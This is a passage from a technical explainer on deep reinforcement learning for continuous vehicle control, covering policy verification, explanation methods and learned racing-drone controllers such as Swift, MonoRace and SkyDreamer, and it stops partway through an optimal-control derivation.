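# Deep reinforcement learning for continuous vehicle control, and how its safety analysis differs from the discrete-action case

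## How a learned controller picks an action, and what verifying and explaining it mean

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network sends commands to a vehicle, usually a simulated one, and a scoring rule rates the results. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that commands that lead to high scores become more likely. Engineers use the method for drones, wheeled robots, cars and ships. A *discrete-action agent* picks one command from a finite list, such as "coast" or "brake hard". A *continuous-action agent* outputs one or more real numbers within limits, such as a steering angle or the thrust of each motor. The type of action affects how the agent is trained, how people can try to prove it safe, and how they can explain what it did.

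A car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is what the controller receives, here the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. The *action* is the braking command, a deceleration between 0 and 8 m/s², which the controller updates ten times a second. The *reward* is a single number given after each action. It could include a large penalty for a collision and small ones for harsh braking and for stopping needlessly far away. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the state into an action.

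Reward at one instant is a poor guide, because gentle braking costs less now and may leave the car unable to stop later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, define as a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At their setting of 0.99, a collision a hundred steps ahead (ten seconds, for this car) counts for about 37 per cent of its full penalty. A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a covers a distance of v²/(2a) before it stops, so at 20 m/s and 40 m from the obstacle it needs a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² to avoid a collision.

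### One score per command

Suppose the car can only coast, brake gently or brake hard. For each action a in state s, Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking that action and following the policy from then on. Earlier designs fed the state and the action into the network together, which took a separate pass for every action. The deep Q-network, or DQN, of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) takes only the state as input and has one output per action, so a single pass produces all the estimates. For the car, the three outputs might be −31, −12 and −18, in which case it brakes gently because −12 is the largest. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same rule, except that during training the agent sometimes picks a different command in order to explore.

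The maximum appears a second time, inside training. After each step the algorithm moves the score of the command just taken towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted best score in the next state s′. With three commands both maxima cost almost nothing.

### When the command is a number

Now let the brake take any value from 0 to 8 m/s². A network cannot have a separate output for each of infinitely many commands, which is why *Reward Machines* (2020) rules out DQN for continuous control. The network could again take the command as an input, and the controller could search for the value with the highest Q. This would be easy for a single brake, where 81 trial values spaced 0.1 m/s² apart would be enough. But the search has to be repeated at every decision and for every remembered step in a training batch, over a curve that may have several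 peaks. Lillicrap and colleagues judged it too slow for large networks and non-trivial action spaces. Dividing each command into bins makes the list of actions finite again, but its length grows exponentially with the number of commands.

Actor-critic methods avoid the search by training two networks. The *actor* maps the state straight to a command, so on the road a single pass through it replaces the maximisation. The *critic* estimates how good a command is, and training uses it to improve the actor. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, worked out how to do this for an actor with no randomness in it. They move the actor's output a little way up the slope of Q, without looking for the top:

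$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\;\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here μ is the actor, θ its weights and J the expected return. Suppose the actor currently outputs 4 m/s² of braking for the car at 40 m and 20 m/s. The term ∇ₐQ is how much the critic's estimate changes with slightly more braking, perhaps +3 for each extra m/s². The term ∇μ is how much the braking changes when each weight changes slightly. Their product gives the direction in which to move the weights, and the expectation averages that direction over the states the car visits. The calculation does not compare commands across the whole range.

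Changing the policy also changes which states the car visits, but Silver and colleagues proved that the gradient formula needs no extra term for this shift. Researchers had previously believed that the gradient of a deterministic policy did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the vehicle. The method also tends to need fewer samples than its equivalent for random policies, because it averages only over states rather than over both states and actions. However, the gradient describes the critic's curve only near the current action, so the actor can settle on a nearby peak when there is a higher one elsewhere. If the critic is inaccurate, the update may not even point in a direction that improves the policy.

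Four actor-critic algorithms come up repeatedly in work on vehicles:

- **DDPG** (deep deterministic policy gradient), from Lillicrap and colleagues, makes the formula usable with large networks by training on a stored buffer of past experience and by computing targets from slowly changing copies of both networks.
- **TD3** (twin delayed DDPG), from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, updates the actor less often than the critics, and adds a little noise to the target command so that similar commands receive similar values.
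- **SAC** (soft actor-critic), in the version of Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in the policy, and adjusts the weight of that bonus automatically.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes commands that turned out better than expected more probable, and removes the incentive to push any command's probability more than about 20 per cent from its old value in one update.

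PPO's critic estimates only the value of a state, so PPO never takes a slope with respect to the command. It can therefore train agents with either continuous or discrete actions. Schulman and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with real-valued commands and on 49 Atari games with discrete ones. Actor-critic methods are thus not limited to continuous actions, and a discrete-action agent can be either a DQN or an actor that outputs one probability per command.

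Fujimoto and colleagues compared the value estimates of DDPG's critic, averaged over 10,000 states, with the returns the policy earned on two simulated walking robots. The critic clearly overestimated the returns in both cases, so a high value from a critic is weak evidence that a manoeuvre is safe, even though training relies on that value. Lillicrap and colleagues used DDPG to control acceleration, braking and steering in a racing simulator. Across repeated runs with the same settings, some policies completed a lap and others never learned to drive sensibly. The best run scored about 1,840 and the average was −393. A safety argument therefore has to be about one particular trained network, because another run with the same settings may produce a policy that drives very differently.

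### Random in training, fixed on the road

An actor trained with DDPG or TD3 outputs a single command, and the training loop adds noise so that the car tries alternatives. SAC and PPO build the randomness into the policy, which is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) over commands with a mean that the network computes from the state. A Gaussian has no limits and a brake does. SAC deals with this by passing the sample through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the whole procedure in one line:

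$$a=\tanh\big(m(s)+\sigma(s)\,\xi\big),\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

with m(s) for the mean, σ(s) for the standard deviation and ξ for the random draw. A final rescaling, 4(1 + a), turns the result into braking between 0 and 8 m/s². A raw value of 0 gives 4 m/s², 0.26 gives about 5, and 3 gives 7.98. Squeezing the samples also changes their probability density, and since SAC needs that density for its randomness bonus, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) includes a correction, subtracting log(1 − tanh²u) from the log-density for each raw value u.

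Exploration noise is usually switched off at test time. Haarnoja and colleagues did this for DDPG and PPO, and used the mean action for SAC. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, the mean action generally earned a higher return than sampled actions on a simulated four-legged robot. The paper notes that the mean is not generally the action with the highest expected return, because training also optimised for randomness.

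Switching off the noise matters a great deal for verification because a Gaussian gives some probability to every number. In every state, a car that kept sampling its actions would have a small chance of hardly braking, so no limit tighter than the physical one could hold with certainty. The mean action is a deterministic function of the state, so a claim about its range is either true or false. Crash statistics from training with noise describe a different controller from the one on the road, which uses the mean action.

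If the network uses the usual building blocks (weighted sums, tanh, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero), the mean action also changes without jumps as the state changes, which makes the policy a *continuous policy*. Continuous actions alone do not guarantee this, because a policy can output real numbers and still jump from one to another. A DQN's command jumps wherever the highest-scoring action changes.

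### Claims about a single output

After training, the weights are fixed and the network is just a function. An *open-loop property* is a claim about its output for a set of inputs, regardless of what happens next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls these properties step-wise and describes each by a network f, a region of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y. The network violates the property exactly when X contains a *counterexample*, an input x for which f(x) is in Y.

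For the car, X might contain every combination of a distance from 38 to 42 m and a speed from 19 to 21 m/s, to allow for sensor error. The most demanding case, 38 m at 21 m/s, requires 5.8 m/s² of steady braking, so an engineer could declare any output below 5.8 unsafe. Testing a million points in this region may find a counterexample, but it cannot show that none exists, because the region holds infinitely many points.

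Steering gives the same query in both forms. In the survey's example a robot with an obstacle straight ahead scores three commands, forward, left and right, as y₀, y₁ and y₂. *Is the forward score ever the largest in this region?*

$$\exists x\in X:\quad y_0(x)\ge y_1(x)\ \text{ and }\ y_0(x)\ge y_2(x)$$

For a continuous-action agent on a road with traffic on both sides, let u(x) be the steering angle and let the permitted interval run from l to h. *Does the steering output ever leave this interval?*

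$$\exists x\in X:\quad u(x)<l\ \text{ or }\ u(x)>h$$

In both cases a "no" is the safe answer. Both conditions are linear inequalities on the network's outputs, so the same software can handle either, and neither needs a model of the vehicle. At this level continuous actions add no difficulty. If anything, the discrete query is slightly more awkward because it compares outputs. For example, over the region the forward score might range from −12 to −8 and the left score from −10 to −6. Those ranges overlap even if the forward score is always exactly 2 below the left score, so bounding the difference between the scores works better than bounding each score separately.

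The tanh at the end of an actor doesn't complicate verification here either. Since tanh always increases, "braking is at least 5.8" is equivalent to "the raw value before tanh is at least 0.485", so the verifier can work with the raw value. However, someone has to choose the interval for a continuous query. In the discrete case, "never drive forward into the obstacle" uses a command already on the list, whereas a steering limit of 2 degrees needs an argument for why 2.1 would be dangerous.

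### What an over-approximation proves

Finding the exact set of outputs for a region takes a lot of computation. For ReLU networks the underlying decision problem is NP-hard, and Marzari and colleagues note that the computation exact methods need grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Many tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every true output and perhaps others. Suppose the last layer of the braking network computes 6 + p − q, where p and q are internal values that each range from 0 to 1 over the region and are always equal. The true output is always 6, but a tool that tracks only the range of each internal value gives an output range of 5 to 7.

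With outputs below 5.8 unsafe, the logic runs as follows.

| Computed set | Relation to the unsafe set | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 to 7.0 | misses it | The property holds, since every true output lies in the computed set |
| 5.0 to 7.0 | partly overlaps it | Nothing: the overlap may contain true outputs or only excess |
| 4.1 to 5.2 | lies wholly inside it | The property fails for every input in the region |

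The middle row is often confusing. An over-approximation that partly overlaps the unsafe set does not prove a fault, and the braking network above, which always outputs 6, falls in this row. Marzari and colleagues define a violation as the computed set lying entirely inside the unsafe one. That condition is sufficient for a violation but too strict as a definition, because a real counterexample can also exist when the two sets only partly overlap.

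After an inconclusive result, the verifier can split the region into smaller boxes and bound the output on each, which usually gives tighter bounds, or it can search directly for a counterexample. Splitting may take exponentially many rounds. Some tools bound the probability of an unsafe output instead of giving a definite answer. Others map all the violating inputs, which is more useful for repairing a controller but can take far longer. On one aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in the survey, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate map covering about 91 per cent of the unsafe inputs took 12.8 seconds.

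In the survey's comparison of tools, methods that propagate bounds through the network scaled better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. The comparison covers open-loop properties of discrete-action policies with ReLU networks. It did not include continuous-action agents, but the result probably also holds for those of similar size because the queries are so similar.

### Claims about the whole drive

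A *closed-loop property* is a claim about how the vehicle and its controller behave together over time. For the car, the property is that from every starting state in some set X₀, the distance to the obstacle stays above zero at every later time. A counterexample is a starting state in X₀ from which the car eventually crashes. To check the property, a verifier computes an over-approximation of the *reachable set*, which is all the states the car can get to from X₀. The table applies again. If the over-approximation never includes a collision state, the car is safe, and if it includes some collision states alongside safe ones, the result is inconclusive. The one adjustment is that the computed set has to lie entirely within the collision states at only one moment to prove failure, because a crash at any time breaks the property.

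Neither kind of property replaces the other. For a car 40 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the open-loop rule requires braking at 5.8 m/s² or more. A policy that brakes at only 3 m/s² for the first second breaks this rule. The car is then moving at 17 m/s with 21.5 m left and needs about 6.7 m/s² to stop, which is within the brake's limit, so the policy still stops in time if it then brakes hard. A policy that brakes at 5.8 m/s² for one second and then eases off to 3 m/s² obeys the rule, but after that second the car is moving at 14.2 m/s with 22.9 m left, and it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s. The rule allows this because it applies only to states inside its region.

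Closed-loop proofs address what people care about, which is whether the car stays safe, but they take more work. They need equations for how the car moves, and the guarantee holds only where those equations are accurate, so a proof for dry asphalt does not cover ice. Errors also build up because each step's over-approximation becomes input to the next. Marzari and colleagues found no standardised benchmarks for this kind of verification, which makes it hard to compare published methods.

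### What counts as an explanation

A proof that the car always stops does not explain why it braked at 5 m/s² at a particular moment. A person might want several things from such an explanation.

One kind of explanation is a *feature attribution*, a score for how much each input contributed to the output. Suppose a policy brakes at exactly v²/2d, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the obstacle. At 20 m/s and 40 m, it brakes at 5 m/s². One more metre per second of speed would add about 0.5 m/s², and one more metre of distance would remove about 0.125. These slopes are a kind of attribution, but their sizes depend on the units. A common alternative measures contributions against a reference state. At a reference of 15 m/s and 60 m, the policy would brake at about 1.9 m/s², leaving a difference of 3.1 to divide between speed and distance. The division depends on which input is changed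 first. Averaging the two orders, the idea behind Shapley values, assigns about 1.8 to speed and 1.3 to distance. A different reference would give different scores, so an attribution is hard to interpret without its reference.

The command a discrete-action agent chooses is a poor target for attribution, because almost every small change in the state leaves it unchanged. Analysts usually attribute an action's score instead, or the difference between two actions' scores.

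People often want to know why a controller chose one action over another, such as braking hard rather than gently. A DQN scores both actions, and the difference between the scores is at least a starting point. A continuous brake has no fixed list of alternatives, so someone has to choose one, say 3 m/s² instead of 5. The critic can score that alternative, but it was trained mostly on commands close to the actor's own, so its estimates are less reliable further away. Simulating the alternative is more reliable. An explanation can also compare states, by finding the smallest change in the situation that would have altered the decision. For a discrete-action agent, this means finding the nearest point where the command switches, but for a continuous-action agent nearly any change alters the output slightly, so someone has to set a threshold for how large a difference in output counts.

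The remaining option is a *surrogate model*, a simpler model, typically a small decision tree, fitted to imitate the policy so that people can read it. The tree's leaves name commands if the agent is discrete and hold numbers or short formulas if it is continuous. Agreement with the original policy is measured as the percentage of matching commands for a discrete agent and as the average error for a continuous one. Both measures can look excellent even when the surrogate is badly wrong in a few rare states, which for a car may be the ones just before a crash. A safety proof for the surrogate also doesn't automatically apply to the network. If someone proves that the surrogate's braking stays within 0.3 m/s² of the network's everywhere in a region, and the surrogate always brakes at 6.1 m/s² or more there, then the network is guaranteed to brake at 5.8 m/s² or more. An average error of 0.3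 m/s² would not guarantee this, because the error in some states could be larger.

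## Racing drones: learned motor commands at hundreds of decisions a second

A quadrotor, a drone with four fixed propellers, climbs, tilts and turns only by changing the speeds of its four motors, whereas a car brakes with a single command. Racing quadrotors fly through a course of square gates at up to about 100 km/h. Three learned controllers show how the field has developed. Swift beat champion pilots in 2022, and MonoRace won a public competition in 2025. SkyDreamer, from the same laboratory as MonoRace, does not use a separate estimate of the drone's position.

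### Setting four motors together

Let ω₁ to ω₄ be the motor speeds. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the thrust and the turning force that rolls the drone sideways are

$$T\propto\omega_1^2+\omega_2^2+\omega_3^2+\omega_4^2,\qquad M_{\text{roll}}\propto-\omega_1^2-\omega_2^2+\omega_3^2+\omega_4^2$$

Pitch, the nose-up or nose-down rotation, has the same form with the signs in a different order. Yaw, the rotation about the vertical axis, comes from the drag of propellers that spin in opposite directions. Speeding up one motor changes all of these at once, so even a pure roll needs a coordinated change in all four motors.

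The motors also need fine settings. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, fitted a model of this kind to a 966 g racing drone with its battery at the front and its computer at the rear. With their numbers, the drone hovers at about 19 per cent of full command, but four equal commands would also pitch it with an angular acceleration of about 15 rad/s², so the motors have to run at slightly different speeds to keep it level. If each motor had eleven levels, in steps of 10 per cent, moving one motor from 20 to 10 per cent would change the roll acceleration by roughly 30 rad/s², enough to reach a roll rate of about 170 degrees per second in a tenth of a second. With 256 levels, the smallest step near hover would change the roll acceleration by only about 1 rad/s².

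But finer levels multiply across the motors. A deep Q-network needs one output for every joint command, meaning every combination of four levels:

$$11^4=14{,}641,\qquad 256^4=4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

A continuous actor needs only four outputs, one per motor, however finely the commands are divided. MonoRace's whole network has about 10,000 weights. If it instead scored every combination of 11 command levels per motor, it would need 14,641 outputs, and its last layer alone would have about 950,000 weights. The network runs on a small flight-control processor with 480 million clock cycles a second, or 960,000 cycles per command at 500 commands a second. At one multiplication per cycle, the scoring would take nearly all of them. A network that scored each motor's 11 levels separately would need only 44 outputs.

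The high control rate favours an actor that produces each command in one pass with little computation. It is less clear whether it also favours graded commands. At 28 m/s the drone moves less than 6 cm in the 2 ms between commands, and in the fitted model a motor closes only about 8 per cent of the gap to its commanded speed in that time. Rapid switching between full and zero command would therefore give a roughly steady intermediate speed, so a fast enough controller with only a few possible commands could imitate a graded one.

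### From turning rates to motor commands

Autonomous racing drones were slow for years. Bahnam and colleagues give a top speed of 0.6 m/s at the first competition in 2016 and 9.2 m/s for the 2019 champion. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Swift, reports that the 2019 champion still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Swift raced in June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

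| | Swift | MonoRace | SkyDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy input | 31 numbers | 24 numbers | 64 × 64 gate mask, rotation rates, motor speeds, gate positions |
| Policy output | Total thrust and three rotation rates | Four motor commands | Four motor commands |
| Rate | 30 camera images a second | 500 commands a second | 90 commands a second |
| Network | 2 layers of 128 units | 3 layers of 64 units | About 12 million parameters |
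| Training | PPO | PPO | Actor-critic inside a learned world model |
| Top speed | About 22 m/s | 28.2 m/s | 21 m/s |

Swift's 31 inputs are the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, the positions of the next gate's four corners, and the previous command. Its outputs are real numbers representing the same commands a human pilot gives with the control sticks, and a conventional feedback controller converts them into motor commands. That controller has quirks. For example, it scales down all four motor signals when one would exceed its limit. A proof about Swift's flight would have to model the feedback controller as well as the network.

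MonoRace removes this middle layer, so its network commands the motors directly. The idea came from work on spacecraft landing, and the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces the winning drone's AI to one of its own laboratories. Bahnam and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, argue that the conventional controller behaves unpredictably close to the motors' limits, where a racing drone spends much of its time. Their network receives the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the next gate, its rotation rates and motor speeds, and the relative position and direction of the following gate. (They give the input as 24 numbers, but the quantities they list add up to 20.) A separate vision system supplies the position by finding the corners of gates in the image from a single camera and combining them with motion measurements in a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm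 for merging noisy measurements with a prediction.

Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, go further by letting the learned system work out where the drone is. They describe SkyDreamer as mapping pixels to motor commands. These pixels come from a black-and-white mask marking the gates, which a separate network produces from each camera image. One mask does not reveal the drone's speed, and different parts of a track can look identical, so SkyDreamer keeps a memory from step to step and also receives the layout of the next few gates.

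### What the reward pays for

All three projects reward progress, which is the reduction in the distance d to the next gate during one step:

$$r_{\text{prog}}=d_{t-1}-d_t$$

Along any route to the gate, these differences add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a detour earns no more reward than the direct line. Discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more.

The remaining reward terms shape how the drone flies. Swift's reward includes a bonus for pointing the camera at the next gate and a penalty for abrupt changes of command. MonoRace's reward can include a bonus for passing a gate and penalties for passing off-centre, spinning fast or letting the next gate drift more than 60 degrees from the camera's axis. SkyDreamer's reward has a gate bonus that is largest at the centre and a penalty for fast rotation. It has no term for looking at gates, but the trained policy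 still turns the camera towards them.

Swift's reward function subtracts 5 points for a crash, and MonoRace's subtracts 10. SkyDreamer has no crash penalty, because Verraest and colleagues found that one hindered learning, but a crash ends the episode and the policy loses the rewards it would have collected later. In all three systems, a crash reduces the total reward by a finite amount that faster flight can offset, so the policy with the highest expected reward may accept a small risk of hitting a gate to save time.

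Left to themselves, these policies made little use of the graded commands available to them. An early MonoRace policy switched almost exclusively between minimum and maximum motor commands, and the motors overheated. SkyDreamer's policies also converged to nearly two-level control in simulation, which on real hardware can burn out the motors. Bahnam and colleagues added a penalty on the change in each motor's command u:

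$$p=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{4}\max\big(|u_i[k]-u_i[k-1]|-\Delta,\;0\big)$$

In Verraest and colleagues' fastest policy, Δ is 0.5, so a command can jump by up to half its full range without penalty. They penalise changes only in the policy's mean command, so the penalty does not reduce the randomness used for exploration. In flight, they use the mean command without noise.

With only two levels per motor, there are 2⁴ = 16 joint commands, which a discrete-action agent could score easily. Those 16 might be nearly enough for lap time alone, which weakens the argument that racing drones need continuous actions because there are too many joint commands to score. The need for smoother commands came from the motors. The training algorithms didn't require continuous actions either. PPO works with both discrete and continuous actions, and so does the update SkyDreamer uses, which raises the probability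 of commands that turned out well.

### Matching the simulator to the drone

Kaufmann and colleagues first trained Swift's policy for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on a workstation. They then flew it for about 50 seconds on the real track while an external motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. From these flights they built one statistical model of the errors in the position estimate and another of the accelerations missing from the simulator. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. They also tested a simpler approach in simulation, using a conventional controller to follow a precomputed optimal path. It was the fastest under ideal conditions but could not complete a lap once the dynamics or the measurements became realistic.

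The rules of the Abu Dhabi competition prohibited motion capture, so Bahnam and colleagues instead varied the simulated drone. At the start of each training episode, they drew 30 physical parameters, including drag, propeller effectiveness and motor delay, from ranges around the fitted values. Each network's name gives its best time in whole seconds. The most cautious, M23, trained with most parameters varying by up to 50 per cent either way. The fastest, M16, trained with narrower ranges for several parameters, such as 15 per cent for maximum motor speed. The two networks also trained with different rewards, so the seven-second gap between them is not due to the ranges alone.

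SkyDreamer needed realistic images as well as realistic physics. Verraest and colleagues varied most physical parameters by 30 per cent, added random disturbances, and simulated delays of 33 ms for images and 11 ms for commands. To give the simulator's perfect gate masks realistic flaws, they trained an image-translation network on about 4,000 unpaired real and simulated masks. The policy then trained largely on predictions from its *world model*, a network that predicts how its internal description of the flight will change after each command. Each predicted flight lasted only 16 steps, or 0.18 seconds, and the critic estimated the value of everything after that. Training took about 50 hours.

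### Race results

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Part of its advantage was a shorter delay from sensing to action, 40 ms against an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in two it was slower.

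MonoRace flew in April 2025 on a track it could not measure in advance, with 11 gates and two laps. It won the individual time trial, the drag race and the knockout tournament against human pilots, in which it beat three former world champions. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, and the fastest human finish in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. None of its three human opponents has a finishing time against it, and MonoRace has none in the final either, so staying in the air probably mattered at least as much as speed in these races. The drone came third in the four-drone race because it could not detect other drones and flew into one. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that the paper appeared in *Science Robotics* on 14 October 2026.

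Human pilots can still beat autonomous drones. At the next championship, in January 2026, TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, flew the fastest autonomous lap in 12.032 seconds, 0.8 seconds ahead of the Delft team, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim then beat TII Racing's drone in a best-of-nine final. The drone hit a gate in the deciding race and did not recover. The Delft team won the multi-drone race this time, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026).

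SkyDreamer completed 15 test flights of five laps each on three small tracks without a crash, at up to 13 m/s. On a larger track it completed five of six flights, though it touched gates in three of them. In the other flight, the drone crashed; its camera angles were outside the training range.

### How much the safety evidence supports

None of the three papers proves a property of its controller, either open-loop or closed-loop. They offer flight records and simulations, and the numbers are small. M23 completed 38 of 43 flights (88.4 per cent). If the flights were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 4 to 25 per cent. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware or development problems, which may well be right, but such failures would still matter for passenger safety.

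M17, the network that won the time trial, crashed in two of its first four flights because violent manoeuvres overloaded the accelerometer. After the team changed the position filter to rely on the drone model during such manoeuvres, M17 completed three flights out of three. The diagnosis is convincing because the corrected filter also reconstructs the recorded crashes accurately. The three flights add little evidence, since a policy that crashed more than half the time could complete three in a row by luck. SkyDreamer's 75 laps are not independent trials, because laps in one flight share a drone, a battery and the lighting. Counted as 15 flights, they are compatible with a crash rate of up to 18 per cent, and the total leaves out one flight that the team had to abort.

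Simulation allows far more trials. Bahnam and colleagues flew each network 100 times in simulation with all 30 parameters varying by up to 30 per cent, and about 90 per cent of the flights succeeded. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates matched less well because the simulator does not reproduce the vision system's errors. A hundred samples also cover very little of the range, since setting each parameter to just its lowest or highest value gives 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion.

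A proof could in principle cover all drones within the 30 per cent limits, but during the real drone's fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds at times exceeded them. The network kept control, which is good evidence of robustness, though the proof would not have applied at those moments. The simulator also advances in 10 ms steps, while the real controller issues a command every 2 ms, so a proof about the simulated loop would concern a slightly different system.

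The four real-valued outputs are a minor part of the difficulty. Checking whether any motor command falls below 5 per cent in a given region is the same kind of query as the one about the steering interval, and MonoRace's policy has only 192 hidden units. M23 uses ReLU units. M16 and M17 use tanh throughout, which rules out exact methods designed for ReLU networks but still allows over-approximation. Deciding which outputs are unsafe is harder, because full power on two motors may be right at the start of a dive and cause a crash a few centimetres later. A useful safety claim has to cover the closed loop, which in the Delft model has 17 state variables without the camera and the Kalman filter. SkyDreamer adds 4,096 pixels and about 12 million parameters. These obstacles come from the vehicle, the sensors and the size of the network, and would remain if the policy chose from a discrete list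 of commands. Other researchers have trained quadrotor controllers together with a safety proof, though not for racing from camera images.

*Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, MAVLab's own account, suggests that the same methods could optimise for safety instead of time. Changing the reward in this way would probably reduce crashes, but engineers would still have only crash statistics and no guarantee of safety.

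### Reading SkyDreamer's internal state

An engineer can look up the position estimate that MonoRace's network received, but SkyDreamer has no separate estimate. At each step, its world model combines the new mask and measurements with its memory to update an internal state, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers. The actor computes the motor commands from that state.

Verraest and colleagues train another network, a *decoder*, to convert the internal state's numbers into named quantities. During training, the simulator supplies the true position, velocity, orientation, camera mounting angles and physical constants such as the maximum motor speed. Training also uses the decoder's errors to adjust the world model, so that the internal state retains this information. In flight, the true values are unavailable, and the decoder's outputs serve as estimates.

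Verraest and colleagues checked the estimates on 20 simulated drones with different physical parameters. Position errors had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 cm and velocity errors about 0.5 m/s. The estimates of thrust effectiveness and maximum motor speed settled within about a second, but those of drag were never better than guesses from the training range. Some estimates drifted during the flight, perhaps because the world model was trained on sequences shorter than 3 seconds and the flights lasted 22 seconds.

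The decoded state is most useful for finding faults. If a drone hits the left side of a gate while the decoder places it in the centre, the estimation is probably at fault. If the decoded position is correct, the commands are the more likely cause. An engineer can also test a revised world model without flying again, by feeding it the recorded masks and measurements and checking whether the estimates improve.

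The decoded values explain much less about why the policy chose a particular set of motor commands. In one flight with a failing battery, the maximum motor speed fell by about 30 per cent. The decoded estimate fell too, and SkyDreamer changed its path and completed all five laps. This does not show that the lower estimate caused the change, because the actor does not receive the decoded values. It works from the internal state, and a quantity that the decoder can extract from that state may have no influence on the commands. Policies from some training runs flew about as well despite noticeably worse parameter estimates, which suggests that the actor does not depend heavily on all of the parameters. A better test, which Verraest and colleagues do not report, would be to alter the internal state so that only the decoded motor speed changes, and then see whether the commands change.

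The decoded position relative to the gate is an exception, because the software uses it to decide when the drone has passed a gate and should head for the next. In the aborted flight, the estimate never crossed the threshold of zero, so the software did not switch to the next gate. The team moved the threshold to 15 cm before the gate.

A decoder of this kind would work equally well for an agent that picked from a list of commands, since it reads the state before the actor produces any output. The decoded estimates also jump slightly from one step to the next. Verraest and colleagues suspect this happens because part of the internal state consists of discrete codes, which switch abruptly between values. The actor receives the same codes, and the mask's pixels are also either on or off. SkyDreamer's policy is therefore discontinuous even though its actions are continuous, and a tiny movement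 of the drone can make the motor commands jump.

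## Graded, binned and two-level commands compared

Without a smoothness penalty, the racing drones' policies mostly switched between the lowest and highest motor commands, although intermediate values were available. A controller that uses only the extreme values of each command is a *two-level controller* (called "bang-bang" in the literature). If vehicles perform almost as well with two-level control, an engineer can give the policy a short list of commands and analyse each one separately.

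### Removing everything between the extremes

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, tested how much performance a policy loses without intermediate commands. In four learning algorithms that normally draw each command from a Gaussian, they replaced the Gaussian with a weighted random choice between the lowest and highest values. The algorithms were PPO, SAC, MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimisation) and DreamerV2. MPO samples commands, rates them with a critic and shifts the policy towards the better ones. DreamerV2 works from camera images and trains the policy inside a world model, as SkyDreamer does.

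The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated machines. They included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a robotic finger, and making two-legged and four-legged robots walk or run. With all four algorithms, the two-level policies earned about as much reward as the Gaussian ones on most tasks.

The exceptions have different causes. One version of the cart task penalizes large commands, and there the two-level policy balanced the pole but kept incurring the penalty because it could not push gently. SAC did worse with two levels on the cart tasks, where its randomness bonus works on a different scale and the policy sometimes converged too early. The two-level version of DreamerV2 struggled to spin the object, but the Gaussian version also had some trouble.

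Seyde and colleagues then sorted the commands that the trained Gaussian policies used over 1,000 steps into 11 bins. On the finger, two-legged and four-legged tasks, most commands were near the limits. On the cart task that penalizes large commands, the policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and near-zero commands to keep it balanced.

Restricting a policy to extreme commands also makes it explore more widely during training, which could hide a weakness in the final controller. To separate exploration from controller performance, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate Gaussian policies that had already been trained. The two-level imitators did well on every task except humanoid walking. Two-level and Gaussian policies were also about equally robust to delayed, noisy or missing sensor readings and to a lower control rate.

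These machines are all simulated, and none is a vehicle. The robots receive 40 to 100 commands a second, and Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robots' bodies smooth out the switching. A car's mass smooths its speed in the same way, but passengers feel the acceleration, which jumps with every command.

### Why the best command is often a limit

Optimal control theory explains the drift to the extremes. Suppose the vehicle's state s changes according to

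$$\dot s=f(s)+g(s)\,a,\qquad -1\le a\le 1$$

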